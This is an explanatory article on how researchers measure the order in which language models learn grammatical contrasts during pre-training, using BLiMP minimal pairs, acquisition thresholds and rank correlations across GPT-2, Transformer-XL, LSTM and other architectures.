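# The order in which language models learn grammar during pre-training, and whether it is the same across architectures and data orders

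## What it means for a language model to learn grammar in stages

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a good model gives "all" a high probability after "So long and thanks for", and "wasn't" a very low one. During pre-training, the first and longest part of training, the model's only task is to predict words in a very large body of text. It receives no rules of grammar, yet a trained model usually gives "The cats annoy Tim" a higher probability than "The cats annoys Tim".

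Researchers who test copies of a language model saved at different points in training find that it gets some grammatical distinctions right very early, some late and some never. Several groups have found much the same order in models that differ in design, initial weights or training text.

Interest in the order comes from research on children, who acquire many constructions in a similar sequence and make similar mistakes. Linguists use that sequence as evidence about how the mind represents grammar, because constructions learned at the same time may depend on the same knowledge. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) proposed studying language models the same way. They pointed out that this only makes sense if different models generalise alike. If the order changed with every training run, it would reflect the particular run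 and not how language models learn in general.

### Prediction and training

Most current models predict the next word from the words to its left. Strictly, they predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English a token is usually a whole word. The main alternative is masked-word prediction, where training hides some of the words and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. BERT, a much-studied model from 2018, is trained this way. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, also uses this method and hides 15% of the words.

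A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The weights start out random. At each training step, the program runs a batch of text through the network, measures how poor the predictions were (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step.

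The Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints that many of these studies use, train for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the 154 checkpoints in each run: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. The early checkpoints are close together because models change quickly at the start of training. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) had their models complete pieces of text at different checkpoints. At step 0 the output was random words. After 100 steps, 99.8% of it was "the", commas and periods. After 1,000 steps most completions contained the phrase "of the first", often several times, and by step 10,000 the models were producing sentences like "This is a great way to make a difference in your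 life."

Step numbers are not directly comparable across studies. A thousand steps covered 33 million tokens in Chang and colleagues' study and about two billion in Pythia's training.

A network's architecture is its layout, and three kinds recur in this research. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to calculate, for each word, how much weight to give each of the other words it can access. Pythia, BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 are transformers. A recurrent network reads the text word by word and updates a running summary as it goes. The LSTM is the classic recurrent design, and RWKV is a modern one that allows faster, parallel training. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a running summary but update it with equations from the study of dynamical systems. A transformer can directly access a subject ten words back, while the other two can use only the information about it that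 their summary has kept. Architectures that differ this much may not learn grammar in the same order.

### Surprisal and n-gram models

The usual measure of how well a model predicted a word is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually occurred:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of three bits. Training a model to predict the next word means lowering its average surprisal.

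For comparison, researchers use n-gram models, which are much older and simpler and predict a word from the n−1 words before it purely by counting. The chapter on n-grams in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) uses a training text of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, and "am" follows it twice. A bigram model (n = 2) therefore gives "am" after "I" a probability of 2/3, which is a surprisal of 0.58 bits. A unigram model (n = 1) uses only word frequency. Since "am" makes up two of the fourteen words, its probability is 1/7 and its surprisal is 2.81 bits, over two bits higher than with one word of context.

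Longer contexts would improve predictions further if there were enough data to count them. But most five-word sequences in a new text never occurred in the text used for counting, however large it was, so a plain count provides no basis for predicting them. A neural network can generalise to sequences that were not in its training text.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

To test for grammar specifically, researchers use minimal pairs: two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The standard English collection is BLiMP, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). One of its pairs is:

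- Many girls insulted themselves.
- Many girls insulted herself.

The model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so one can equally add up the surprisals and see which sentence has the lower total. In this pair the first three words are the same and cancel out, and the result depends almost entirely on the last one. (A masked model needs a workaround. Chen and colleagues used a standard one that hides each word in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.)

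A bigram model can't reliably get this right, because the only context it has is "insulted". A 5-gram model also has "girls" in its context, but that helps only if it has counted the right sequence. Warstadt and colleagues built a 5-gram model from 3.1 billion tokens of news text, and it scored 47.9% on this type of agreement, while guessing would score 50%. An LSTM scored 91.7% and GPT-2 scored 99.6%.

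BLiMP has 67 such sets, or paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. They fall into twelve phenomena, from subject-verb agreement to "island effects", which are limits on where a question word can come from ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?"). A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote. The majority vote of twenty human raters matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

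Scores vary a lot by phenomenon. The GPT-2 that was nearly perfect on "themselves" got 70.6% on islands, and the LSTM scored below chance on them. Warstadt and colleagues retrained the LSTM on different amounts of text, from 125,000 to 64 million words. Each doubling of the text added about six percentage points on reflexives like "themselves" and less than half a point on islands. These results hint at an order, although they come from separate models trained on different amounts of text, not from one model tracked as it learns.

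BLiMP has been the default benchmark ever since. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers and found that 42 used a benchmark, 29 of them BLiMP. The best models now match or beat the human scores in most categories, but results are still uneven. The median model scores above 85% on every kind of agreement and below 75% on islands, quantifiers and several other phenomena where syntax and meaning interact. Most of the work they reviewed is on English.

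### Three meanings of "stage"

People who write that language models learn "in stages" can mean quite different things.

Models have a **shared order of skills** if they master the BLiMP paradigms in a similar order. This can be measured by ranking the paradigms by when each model masters them and comparing the rankings. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, did this for 48 copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed and found an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would be identical rankings, 0 no relation). Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, report a correlation of 0.81 across models from four families. However, most of their 91 tasks test skills such as copying, translation and arithmetic rather than grammar, and the agreement held only when a task counted as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy.

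Models can learn skills in a shared order while learning them in parallel, at different speeds. Evanson and colleagues found that scores on 95% of their tests, including those the models mastered last, began to improve within the first 300 steps. Models may also never learn some skills. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) sorted the 67 paradigms by how performance changed over training and found some where the model came to favour the ungrammatical sentence early on and never recovered.

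Another meaning is a **shared sequence of phases** in models' overall behaviour, rather than in a particular skill. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tracked how well simple statistics account for the probabilities that models give to words in ordinary sentences. At first the influence of word frequency rises steeply. Then it falls while the influence of five-word sequences rises, and after that both level off. What counts as a phase depends on what is measured. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also divides training into three phases, but these are a slow start, a period of fast learning and a plateau, and their boundaries need not fall in the same places.

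Finally there are **breakthroughs**, sudden changes within a short stretch of training. Chen and colleagues give a definition. For a measured quantity f and a window Δ, the break is the step t that maximises

[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

It is the point where the curve turns upward most sharply. In their BERT models, attention to grammatically related words jumped at a consistent point in training, and BLiMP accuracy turned sharply upward soon afterwards.

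Evidence for one of these kinds of stage is weak evidence for the others, because they can occur separately. Models could learn skills in a fixed order without a single sudden jump, and two models could move from word frequency to longer sequences at the same point in training but learn the paradigms in different orders.

### What two training runs can have in common

Whether a shared order is surprising depends on what else the models share. The smallest change is to the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The seed usually sets both the starting weights and the shuffling of the training text, and in PolyPythias it also changes how the program packs documents into sequences. If two runs with different seeds give different results, any of these could be the cause. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting weights by using five models that start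 from different weights but receive the same text in the same order.

The effect of architecture is harder to isolate, because published models tend to differ in many other ways too. In the original BLiMP results, GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall and Transformer-XL, another transformer, scored 69.6%, but GPT-2 had roughly a hundred times as much training text. The LSTM, with about as much text as Transformer-XL, scored 69.8%. Michaelov and colleagues avoided this problem by training a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV model of similar size on the same text at the same steps, and repeating this for six seeds.

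Studies also vary the model's size and its training text. Van der Wal and colleagues cover five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Choshen and colleagues trained the same small transformer separately on Wikipedia and books, web pages, film subtitles, and news. A curriculum keeps the same text but puts it in a deliberate order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests several such orderings, including one by variety of verbs and one by word frequency.

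### Where a shared order could come from

Suppose that models do learn grammar in much the same order. Why would they?

The order could come from the language itself, since constructions differ in how common they are and in how many operations they take to build. Rarity and complexity usually go together. Nested clauses, for example, are both rarer and more complex than plain ones, and Evanson and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the two. There is some direct evidence that exposure matters. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) split BLiMP pairs by whether the key phrase had occurred word for word in the training text. On five types of contrast, models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. The paper selected contrasts where such a delay was measurable, and a sixth candidate showed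 no delay, so the pattern holds for some of grammar but perhaps not all of it.

The order could also come from the training process. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. If that is the main cause, the order should stay the same when the training text changes. But "simple" often has no independent definition, as Liu and colleagues note, and it is tempting to apply the word to whatever the network learned first.

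The order may well depend on both the training text and the network. Word frequency is a property of the text, but it is also about the easiest thing for a network to learn. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may be the largest factor behind the phases they see. We cannot separate these causes from agreement between models alone, since nearly all the models in these studies were trained on English by gradient descent, using some form of word prediction.

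The order may simply come from the test. BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and odd meanings, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). Some of its paradigms do not require grammar at all. Choshen and colleagues found that a unigram model, which uses only word frequencies, got seven of the 67 paradigms completely right and eight completely wrong. A network that initially favours frequent words would therefore appear to learn the first group at once and the second group late. Shortcuts affect harder constructions too. Evanson and colleagues' models scored above chance on verb agreement across relative clauses, but apparently by matching the verb to the nearest noun, because they failed when that noun differed in number from the subject.

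Still, the test is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, any two models with the same average score should do well on the same paradigms. Choshen and colleagues found that this holds reasonably well between neural networks, but not between a network and a 5-gram model.

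## How the order of learning is measured

The measured similarity between two learning orders depends on which checkpoints are tested, how the results are scored and smoothed, when a skill counts as learned, and how runs are compared. Evanson and colleagues made fairly typical choices. They tested each of their 48 copies of GPT-2 every 100 steps on 96 sets of minimal pairs from BLiMP and two other collections. They averaged each score over six neighbouring checkpoints, noted the step at which the model first reached 90% of its final score on each skill, and ranked the skills by that step. Each of these choices can change the ranking, and the criterion for calling a skill learned can reverse it.

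### Checkpoints and scores

Evenly spaced checkpoints tend to be either too sparse early in training or needlessly dense late. Chang and colleagues let the gap between checkpoints widen steadily, from 100 steps at the start of a million-step run to 25,000 at the end. The nth checkpoint then falls at

step(n) = (100 × 1,000,000 / 24,900) × (e^(0.0249n) − 1)

The checkpoints are at steps 0, 101, 205 and so on up to 981,536, for a total of 222. Saving one every 100 steps would have produced 10,000.

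An acquisition time can't be more precise than the gap between checkpoints, and skills that a model learns before the first checkpoint can't be put in order. Liu and colleagues used about twenty checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each run. That may be enough for arithmetic and translation, but it would probably miss much of the learning of grammar. In *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024), models with the Pythia design barely improved on most phenomena during the first 100 million tokens and then improved drastically. In the original Pythia runs, 100 million tokens takes about 50 steps, so a study that used only every thousandth step would miss the start of that improvement.

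The score for a skill is the share of test items the model gets right. BLiMP's paradigms are large enough that one pair barely changes the score, but many of Liu and colleagues' tasks have only 20 items, so a single answer changes it by five percentage points.

Accuracy also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, so researchers smooth the curves. The simplest method is a moving average, which Evanson and colleagues used. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) instead fits each BLiMP curve with a fifth-order polynomial, which can change direction at most four times. Smoothing makes it less likely that a high score at one checkpoint, reached by chance, is counted as the moment of learning. Another safeguard is to require the score to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row, as Liu and colleagues did in one of their analyses.

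### When a skill counts as learned

With an absolute threshold, a skill counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches a fixed value θ:

A(t) ≥ θ

Muckatira and colleagues set θ at 80%. Evanson and colleagues used 55% when they compared their models with children, but not for their main ranking.

With a relative threshold, the bar is a share α of the model's own final score on that skill:

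A(t) ≥ α × A(final)

Evanson and colleagues' main criterion is a relative threshold, set at 90% of the final score (α = 0.9). Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, but measured them against the best score in the run.

A fixed accuracy threshold and a threshold relative to final accuracy can put the same skills in opposite orders. Suppose a model's accuracy on two skills never falls during training. On subject-verb agreement, it reaches 65% at step 1,000 and 85.5% at step 5,000, and ends at 95%. On island constraints, it reaches 63% at step 2,000 and 65% at step 4,000, and ends at 70%. The model learns agreement first if the threshold is 65% accuracy, but island constraints first if the threshold is 90% of final accuracy.

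| Criterion | Agreement learned | Islands learned | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% accuracy | step 1,000 | step 4,000 | agreement |
| 80% accuracy | between steps 1,000 and 5,000 | never | agreement |
| 90% of final score | step 5,000 (85.5%) | step 2,000 (63%) | islands |

From step 1,000 onwards, this model is always better at agreement than at islands. Islands still come first under the relative threshold because the model improves little on them after step 2,000. Both orders are valid, since an absolute threshold shows when a model reaches a given level of performance and a relative one shows when it has nearly finished improving. But people who ask which construction a model learns first usually mean which one reaches a given level first.

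The relative threshold has a further problem with minimal pairs, because guessing already scores 50%. If a model ends at 55% on some skill, 90% of that is 49.5%, which an untrained model can reach by chance. The same is true of any skill with a final score below about 55.6%. This may explain an odd result in Evanson and colleagues' ranking. Agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills their models learned, while a contrast that looks much harder, involving questions with a long-distance gap, was among the first. They suggest that skills with very low final accuracy can cross the 90% threshold early through noise.

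Applying the percentage only to the gain above chance would avoid this, and would put the thresholds in the example at 90.5% for agreement and 68% for islands. The result would still depend on when training stopped, because a longer run might raise the final score on islands and so change the point at which the model counts as having learned them.

For single words, researchers use surprisal instead of accuracy. They usually count a word as acquired when its surprisal first falls halfway from chance to the lowest value it reaches. Chang and colleagues' models choose among 50,004 tokens, so chance is log₂ 50,004, or about 15.6 bits. If a word's lowest surprisal is 3.6 bits, its age of acquisition is the training step at which its surprisal first falls to 9.6 bits, usually given as a logarithm.

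Chang and Bergen, who introduced this criterion in 2022, averaged surprisal over all occurrences of a word and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls once and levels off. Chang and colleagues later fitted a separate curve to each occurrence. Surprisal for a single occurrence often rises and falls several times, so they used a smoothing spline, a curve made of 25 short segments that can follow those changes.

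The halfway criterion is still relative, so it can also make something a model never learns look as if it was learned early. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 word occurrences that seemed to be among the earliest learned, even though the word was very improbable given the four words before it. In 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%.

### Comparing two rankings

Once each run has a ranking of skills, the usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n skills and no ties, and d is the difference between a skill's ranks in the two runs, then

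ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If two runs learn four skills in the same order, except that the first two are swapped, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A model that takes twice as long to learn every skill has the same ranking, so its speed does not affect ρ.

Evanson and colleagues calculated the correlation for all 1,128 pairs of their 48 models and got an average of 0.74. To check whether chance could explain this average, they ran a permutation test, shuffling the ranks of one model in each pair and recalculating the average 1,000 times. No shuffled average was as high as the real one, so p < 0.001.

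This test is easy to pass. With 64 skills in the ranking and a separate shuffle for each pair, nearly all the shuffled averages would lie within about 0.01 of zero, so even a real average of 0.05 would pass. The test rules out that the orders are unrelated, but whether models share an order depends on the size of the correlation, and a correlation of 0.74 still allows quite a lot of difference between the orders.

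Permutation tests can also check a single gap in learning time. Muckatira and colleagues wanted to know whether models really learn familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, so they divided the same sentence pairs at random into groups of the same two sizes, 1,000 times. The p-value is

p = (c + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random splits and c is the number that give a lag at least as long as the real one. Even if no random split does, p is 1/1,001 and not zero.

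### Performance vectors

A different approach does without acquisition times. Choshen and colleagues describe each checkpoint by its performance vector, the list of its accuracies on all 67 BLiMP paradigms:

pv(L_t) = [acc(L_t, p₁), acc(L_t, p₂), …, acc(L_t, p₆₇)]

Here L_t is the model L at time t. Two models are compared by the Pearson correlation between their vectors, which is high if the same paradigms are easy for both and the same ones are hard. An average score can't show this, because two models could both average 70% while succeeding on different constructions. Yet of the 25 papers with BLiMP scores that Graichen and colleagues analysed, 14 gave only the average.

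A performance vector needs no threshold, but the correlation between two models' vectors at one checkpoint shows whether they score well on the same skills at that point, not whether they learned them in the same order. Suppose that at step 10,000 two models both score 95% on reflexives, 95% on choosing "this book" over "this books", and 55% on islands. Their vectors correlate perfectly, even if one model learned reflexives first and the other learned them second.

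Repeating the comparison throughout training helps, because if two models' vectors are nearly identical at every checkpoint, their orders of learning can't differ much. A high correlation alone is slightly weaker evidence, because it doesn't reflect the overall level of the scores and gives extra weight to extreme ones. Word frequency alone can produce such extremes, as the unigram model showed. Choshen and colleagues report that Spearman correlations, which depend less on extremes, led to similar conclusions.

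Neither method is designed to find phases or breakthroughs. Researchers look for those with tools such as the break-point formula, or hidden Markov models that divide a training run into a small number of states.

### Aligning models that learn at different speeds

Performance vectors depend on how fast a model learns. A large model may be far ahead of a small one at step 10,000, so comparing them at that step would mix up what they have learned with how fast they learned it.

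Choshen and colleagues therefore replaced training steps with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Comparing two models at the same perplexity means comparing them when they are equally good at prediction. The comparison only works if both models divide text into the same tokens, because a model that predicts shorter pieces has an easier task at each one. For this reason, Choshen and colleagues could not align Transformer-XL with their GPT-2 models.

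The alternative is to align models by average BLiMP accuracy. Choshen and colleagues took one checkpoint of a larger GPT-2 and correlated its accuracy vector with that of every checkpoint of a smaller one. The correlation rose as the smaller model trained, peaked above 0.9 when the two had about the same average accuracy, and then fell. Matching the averages doesn't guarantee such a peak, because a Pearson correlation doesn't depend on them. The comparison with a 5-gram model had no peak.

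Alignment discards information about how long each stage of learning lasts. A model that spends most of its training at 60% accuracy can look identical, once aligned, to one that passes through that stage in a few hundred steps.

### Curves that start low, dip or fall

All the criteria above suit a curve that starts near 50%, climbs and levels off. Many curves look quite different. Bunzeck and Zarrieß studied these curves in *Fifty Shapes of BLiMP* (2024).

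On three paradigms, Choshen and colleagues' small GPT-2 consistently preferred the wrong sentence at first, and its accuracy rose from 0%. A model that starts so far below chance has a lot to learn before it reaches the level of guessing, so a late acquisition time partly reflects its initial bias.

Choshen and colleagues found that models do well on some BLiMP paradigms at first and then get worse. One such paradigm has pairs like "Ann says that she left" and "Ann says that herself left". Always preferring "she" to "herself" gives a perfect score, and a simple n-gram model can learn to do that. Choshen and colleagues connect this pattern with their finding that networks early in training resemble n-gram models. A fixed accuracy threshold would count such a paradigm as one of the first skills learned. So would a threshold of 90% of the final score, because the early scores are already higher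 than the final one.

Some learning curves dip and recover. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* tested 705 checkpoints, from five model sizes and three seeds, and found U-shaped curves for many phenomena. Each point was an average over 15 models, so a quirk of one run is unlikely to be the cause. The paper traces one decline to a preference for "any" that the models developed in the noun phrase before they had any preference in the verb phrase. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) found the opposite shape in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. Their GPT-2 first improved on reflexives that come before the noun they refer to, as in "It is herself that Karen admires", and then got worse, ending at 36.2% after ten billion tokens. On a curve like that, 90% of the best score can be far from 90% of the final score.

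Splitting the test set often helps, because average accuracy can hide opposing changes. Evanson and colleagues' models were biased towards plural verbs early in training. Their accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply and then fell, while their accuracy on singular verbs fell and then rose. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied errors where the verb agrees with a nearby noun instead of its subject. They tracked each sentence type separately and found distinct phases in which the models' behaviour matched particular rules of thumb.

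### Skills that no model learns

Some paradigms are too hard for every model in a comparison. Renduchintala and Bhatia list four on which Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scores between 49.6% and 63.8%, although its BLiMP average is 84.2%. With a threshold of 80%, these four paradigms have no acquisition time.

Liu and colleagues rank all unlearned tasks as tied for last, which can inflate the correlation considerably. If two models learn the same five of ten skills, but in unrelated orders, Spearman's ρ is still 0.86, only because the same five unlearned skills are tied for last in both rankings. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found more agreement between models with absolute thresholds than with relative ones, since a relative threshold leaves hardly any task unlearned.

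The other option is to leave such skills out. Evanson and colleagues ranked only the 64 skills, out of 96, that all their models learned to an above-chance level. Muckatira and colleagues kept only six of 67 paradigms, after dropping those that already averaged 70% in the first 300 steps, those that never reached 80%, and those that failed some further requirements. Leaving skills out avoids the artificial ties, but the result then describes only the skills that suit the method.

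### Tests that reward a shortcut

How informative a learning curve is depends on the sentences used to measure it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) requires the two sentences in a minimal pair to express the same message, and the ungrammatical one to contain exactly one error. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerges" do not qualify, because the second sentence has more than one error. BLiMP is less strict. It includes the pair "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell", which have different subjects. A model's preference between these two depends partly on how often it has seen "Galileo" and "this car" at the start of a sentence.

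BLiMP also relies on fairly common words. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, generated new versions of all 67 paradigms with words from three frequency bands. The typical content word occurs about 18 times per million words in the original, and about once in 14 million in their rarest band. Overall accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower in the rarest band than in the most common one, depending on the model, which is reassuring for BLiMP as a test of grammar. The losses were concentrated in contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive, while accuracy on agreement stayed about the same or improved. White and Arase tested only fully trained models. If the same holds during training, the choice of test words would affect the measured date for learning the passive much more than the date for agreement.

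The most direct check for shortcuts is to give the same pairs to an n-gram model. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) does this for words like "ever" and "anymore", which normally need a negation or a question nearby. BLiMP's 7,000 pairs for this phenomenon all use "ever", while *BLiMPPI* has over 12,000 pairs in 33 languages, built from naturally occurring sentences. Its 5-gram models scored 52.8% in Czech, close to guessing, but 89.5% in Finnish. The neural models did worst on the pairs that the n-gram models could not solve and in languages with little training text.

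Pairs made from natural sentences can also be faulty. When speakers checked samples in 17 of the languages, 9.6% of their judgements were that a pair did not show the intended contrast. The figure for English was 30%. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

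## Whether different architectures learn grammar in the same order

GPT-2 models of different sizes learn BLiMP's contrasts in nearly the same order. This is much less certain for models with a very different design, such as recurrent networks or state-space models, because hardly anyone has tracked their scores on each paradigm during training. Most of the evidence still comes from the study by Choshen and colleagues that first raised the question. They got the idea from image classifiers, which also tend to learn their examples in a shared order.

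### The first comparison

Choshen and colleagues mostly worked with a 4-layer version of GPT-2 because training many full-sized, 12-layer ones was too expensive. They trained four of the small models with different seeds, one 12-layer GPT-2, and two sizes of Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries some information over from earlier stretches of text. The main training text was English Wikipedia (2.1 billion words) and a collection of books (854 million words). They also used published BLiMP scores for an LSTM, a Transformer-XL and a much larger GPT-2, all fully trained by other groups.

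Before training, the performance vectors of the four 4-layer models had a correlation of zero. By step 10,000 the correlation was extremely high, and it stayed high. By then, largely the same paradigms were easy or hard for all four models, though the models were still poor at prediction. Their perplexity was 10.9 at step 10,000, compared with 6.7 at step 70,000.

The correlation between the 4-layer and 12-layer models, compared at equal perplexity, was above 0.9 throughout training. The larger model apparently learns grammar in the same order as the smaller one, though it ends up learning more.

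The two sizes also agreed on individual sentence pairs. This doesn't follow from the first result, because two models could both score 65% on a paradigm while getting different pairs right. Choshen and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of pairs on which the models agree (both right or both wrong) and P_e is the share expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.83. If both models score 65% on a paradigm, they would agree on 54.5% of the pairs by chance (0.65² + 0.35²), and a kappa of 0.83 means they agree on about 92%. Only two paradigms had a kappa as low as 0.5 to 0.6.

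Part of this agreement may come from the training text, which was the same for both models. Muckatira and colleagues found that models master pairs with familiar phrases first, and saw the same general tendency in models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters. Two models trained on the same text are exposed to the same phrases, so the same pairs may be easy for both, whatever they have learned about grammar.

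Correlations with the three outside models were lower, between 0.6 and 0.8. For comparison, the correlation with human accuracy on the same paradigms levelled off below 0.5.

| Compared with a 4-layer GPT-2 | Main difference | How compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other 4-layer GPT-2s | seed | during training, same step | very high correlation from step 10,000 |
| 12-layer GPT-2 | size | during training, equal perplexity | correlation above 0.9 |
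| Transformer-XL, two sizes | design and vocabulary | during training, by looking at the curves | similar general tendencies |
| LSTM, Transformer-XL and large GPT-2 from other groups | design, size, training text | only after their training had ended | correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 |

Choshen and colleagues describe the 4-layer and 12-layer models as different architectures, but both are GPT-2, which is one architecture in the usual sense of the word. The highest figure, above 0.9, therefore comes from two sizes of the same architecture.

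Besides GPT-2, Transformer-XL is the only architecture that Choshen and colleagues followed through training, and its results are hard to interpret because its perplexity is not comparable with GPT-2's. They stopped the larger run after 600,000 steps, when its perplexity was still high, and it never improved on some paradigms, including agreement between words like "this" and their nouns. They think the model had only reached an earlier stage of learning. They may well be right, but without a common scale it is difficult to tell whether a model is behind or learning in a different order.

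The LSTM evidence has a different gap, since final scores show nothing about when it learned each contrast.

### Is learning one-dimensional?

Choshen and colleagues go further than a shared order. They propose that learning is approximately one-dimensional, meaning that a model's average accuracy is enough to predict its accuracy on each paradigm. In symbols, for any neural language model L at time t,

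pv(L_t) ≈ g(a)

where a is the model's average BLiMP accuracy at that time and g is a function that gives 67 separate accuracies and is the same for every model. To predict what a new model with an average of 65% has mastered, one could take any other model at the moment when it averaged 65% and read off its scores. Size, architecture and training text would affect how fast and how far a model travels along this path, but not the path itself. The path doesn't have to go upwards on every paradigm. If accuracy on some contrast falls, it should fall at the same point for every model.

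If this is right, two models should be most alike when their average accuracies match, and less alike as the gap widens in either direction. The comparison of the 4-layer model with checkpoints of the 12-layer model fits this prediction, since their similarity peaks near the point where their accuracies are equal.

The test with outside models is weaker because it could show only the rise in correlation, not the fall after the peak. The 4-layer model's best average was 67%, below the scores of all three outside models. The correlation would be likely to rise anyway as a model improves and its scores become less erratic, so the fall is the more distinctive prediction.

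The same three outside models also provide a little evidence against a strictly one-dimensional account. The LSTM and the Transformer-XL have almost the same average, so under that account they should have almost the same individual accuracies and be equally similar to GPT-2. But both the 4-layer and the 12-layer GPT-2 were more similar to the LSTM, even though Transformer-XL is a transformer like GPT-2 and the LSTM is not. The similarity between models here apparently does not come from belonging to the same family.

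Two architectures can also learn grammar in "approximately" the same order and still differ considerably on individual paradigms. At a correlation of 0.9, one model's scores account for 81% of the variance in the other's. If accuracies differ between paradigms with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the best linear prediction would typically be off by about 11 points. At a correlation of 0.7, it would be off by about 18 points, enough to separate guessing from a respectable score.

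The review by Graichen and colleagues also supports the claim, with evidence from fully trained transformers. They found that models ranked in a highly consistent order across BLiMP's phenomena, so a model that does better than another on agreement usually also does better on islands. If the rankings were perfectly consistent, the models would form a single chain, each at least as good as the previous one on every phenomenon, and a model's place in the chain would largely determine its scores. This is close to what Choshen and colleagues propose, and it is based on far more models than they studied. But the review compared models on broad phenomena, not individual paradigms, and left out recurrent networks.

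### What the early stages resemble

To find out what a model relies on at each stage, Choshen and colleagues correlated the 4-layer GPT-2's performance vector with those of much simpler models, including n-gram models with n from 1 to 5 and two altered versions of the same GPT-2.

The first altered version is a "bag of words", which uses all the preceding words but not their order. Removing the network's position information had little effect by itself, presumably because each position receives input only from the words before it and the network can recover the order from that. So Choshen and colleagues also replaced attention with a plain average over the preceding words. The second version also ignores order but uses only the last five words.

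At first the 4-layer model's profile was strongly correlated with the unigram model's, but the correlation soon dropped. Early in training, the two bag-of-words versions matched this profile better than the n-gram models did. Later the n-gram models matched it better, which suggests that the network first uses which words came before and only later their order. By the end, the five-word version matched the profile much less closely than the full bag of words did, a sign that the network was using more distant context.

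The length of the test sentences and their syntactic depth (the longest path from a word to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree) were both weak predictors of which paradigms would be hard for the model. Depth predicted difficulty less well than length early in training, but better by the end.

The 12-layer GPT-2 gave similar results, but the Transformer-XL results were less clear. Five-word context mattered more than the full bag of words at the start, as expected, but the correlations with the bag-of-words versions did not drop later. Choshen and colleagues again attributed this to the model's early stage of training. The Transformer-XL results are therefore incomplete evidence that a second architecture goes through the same sequence.

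### Which contrasts rise together

BLiMP's paradigms fall into four fields: morphology, syntax, semantics, and a mixed field of syntax and semantics. In the 4-layer GPT-2, accuracy on the morphology paradigms, which mostly test agreement and irregular word forms, rose gradually along similar curves to a median of 85%. Accuracy on the mixed paradigms levelled off near chance. The syntax and semantics paradigms had no typical curve.

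Choshen and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the learning curves into ten clusters by shape, without using their linguistic categories. In some clusters accuracy improved steadily, in some it barely moved from 50%, and in some it was perfect almost immediately. In others it was below chance, sometimes falling to nearly zero as training continued.

Many clusters drew mainly on one broad field but often mixed quite different phenomena within it. Choshen and colleagues cautiously conclude that linguists' categories do not match the groupings in a network's learning very well. When children acquire constructions together, linguists take this as a sign that the constructions depend on the same piece of knowledge. The same may be true of clustered phenomena in morphology, but two unrelated skills can also improve at the same time because both become learnable at about the same point.

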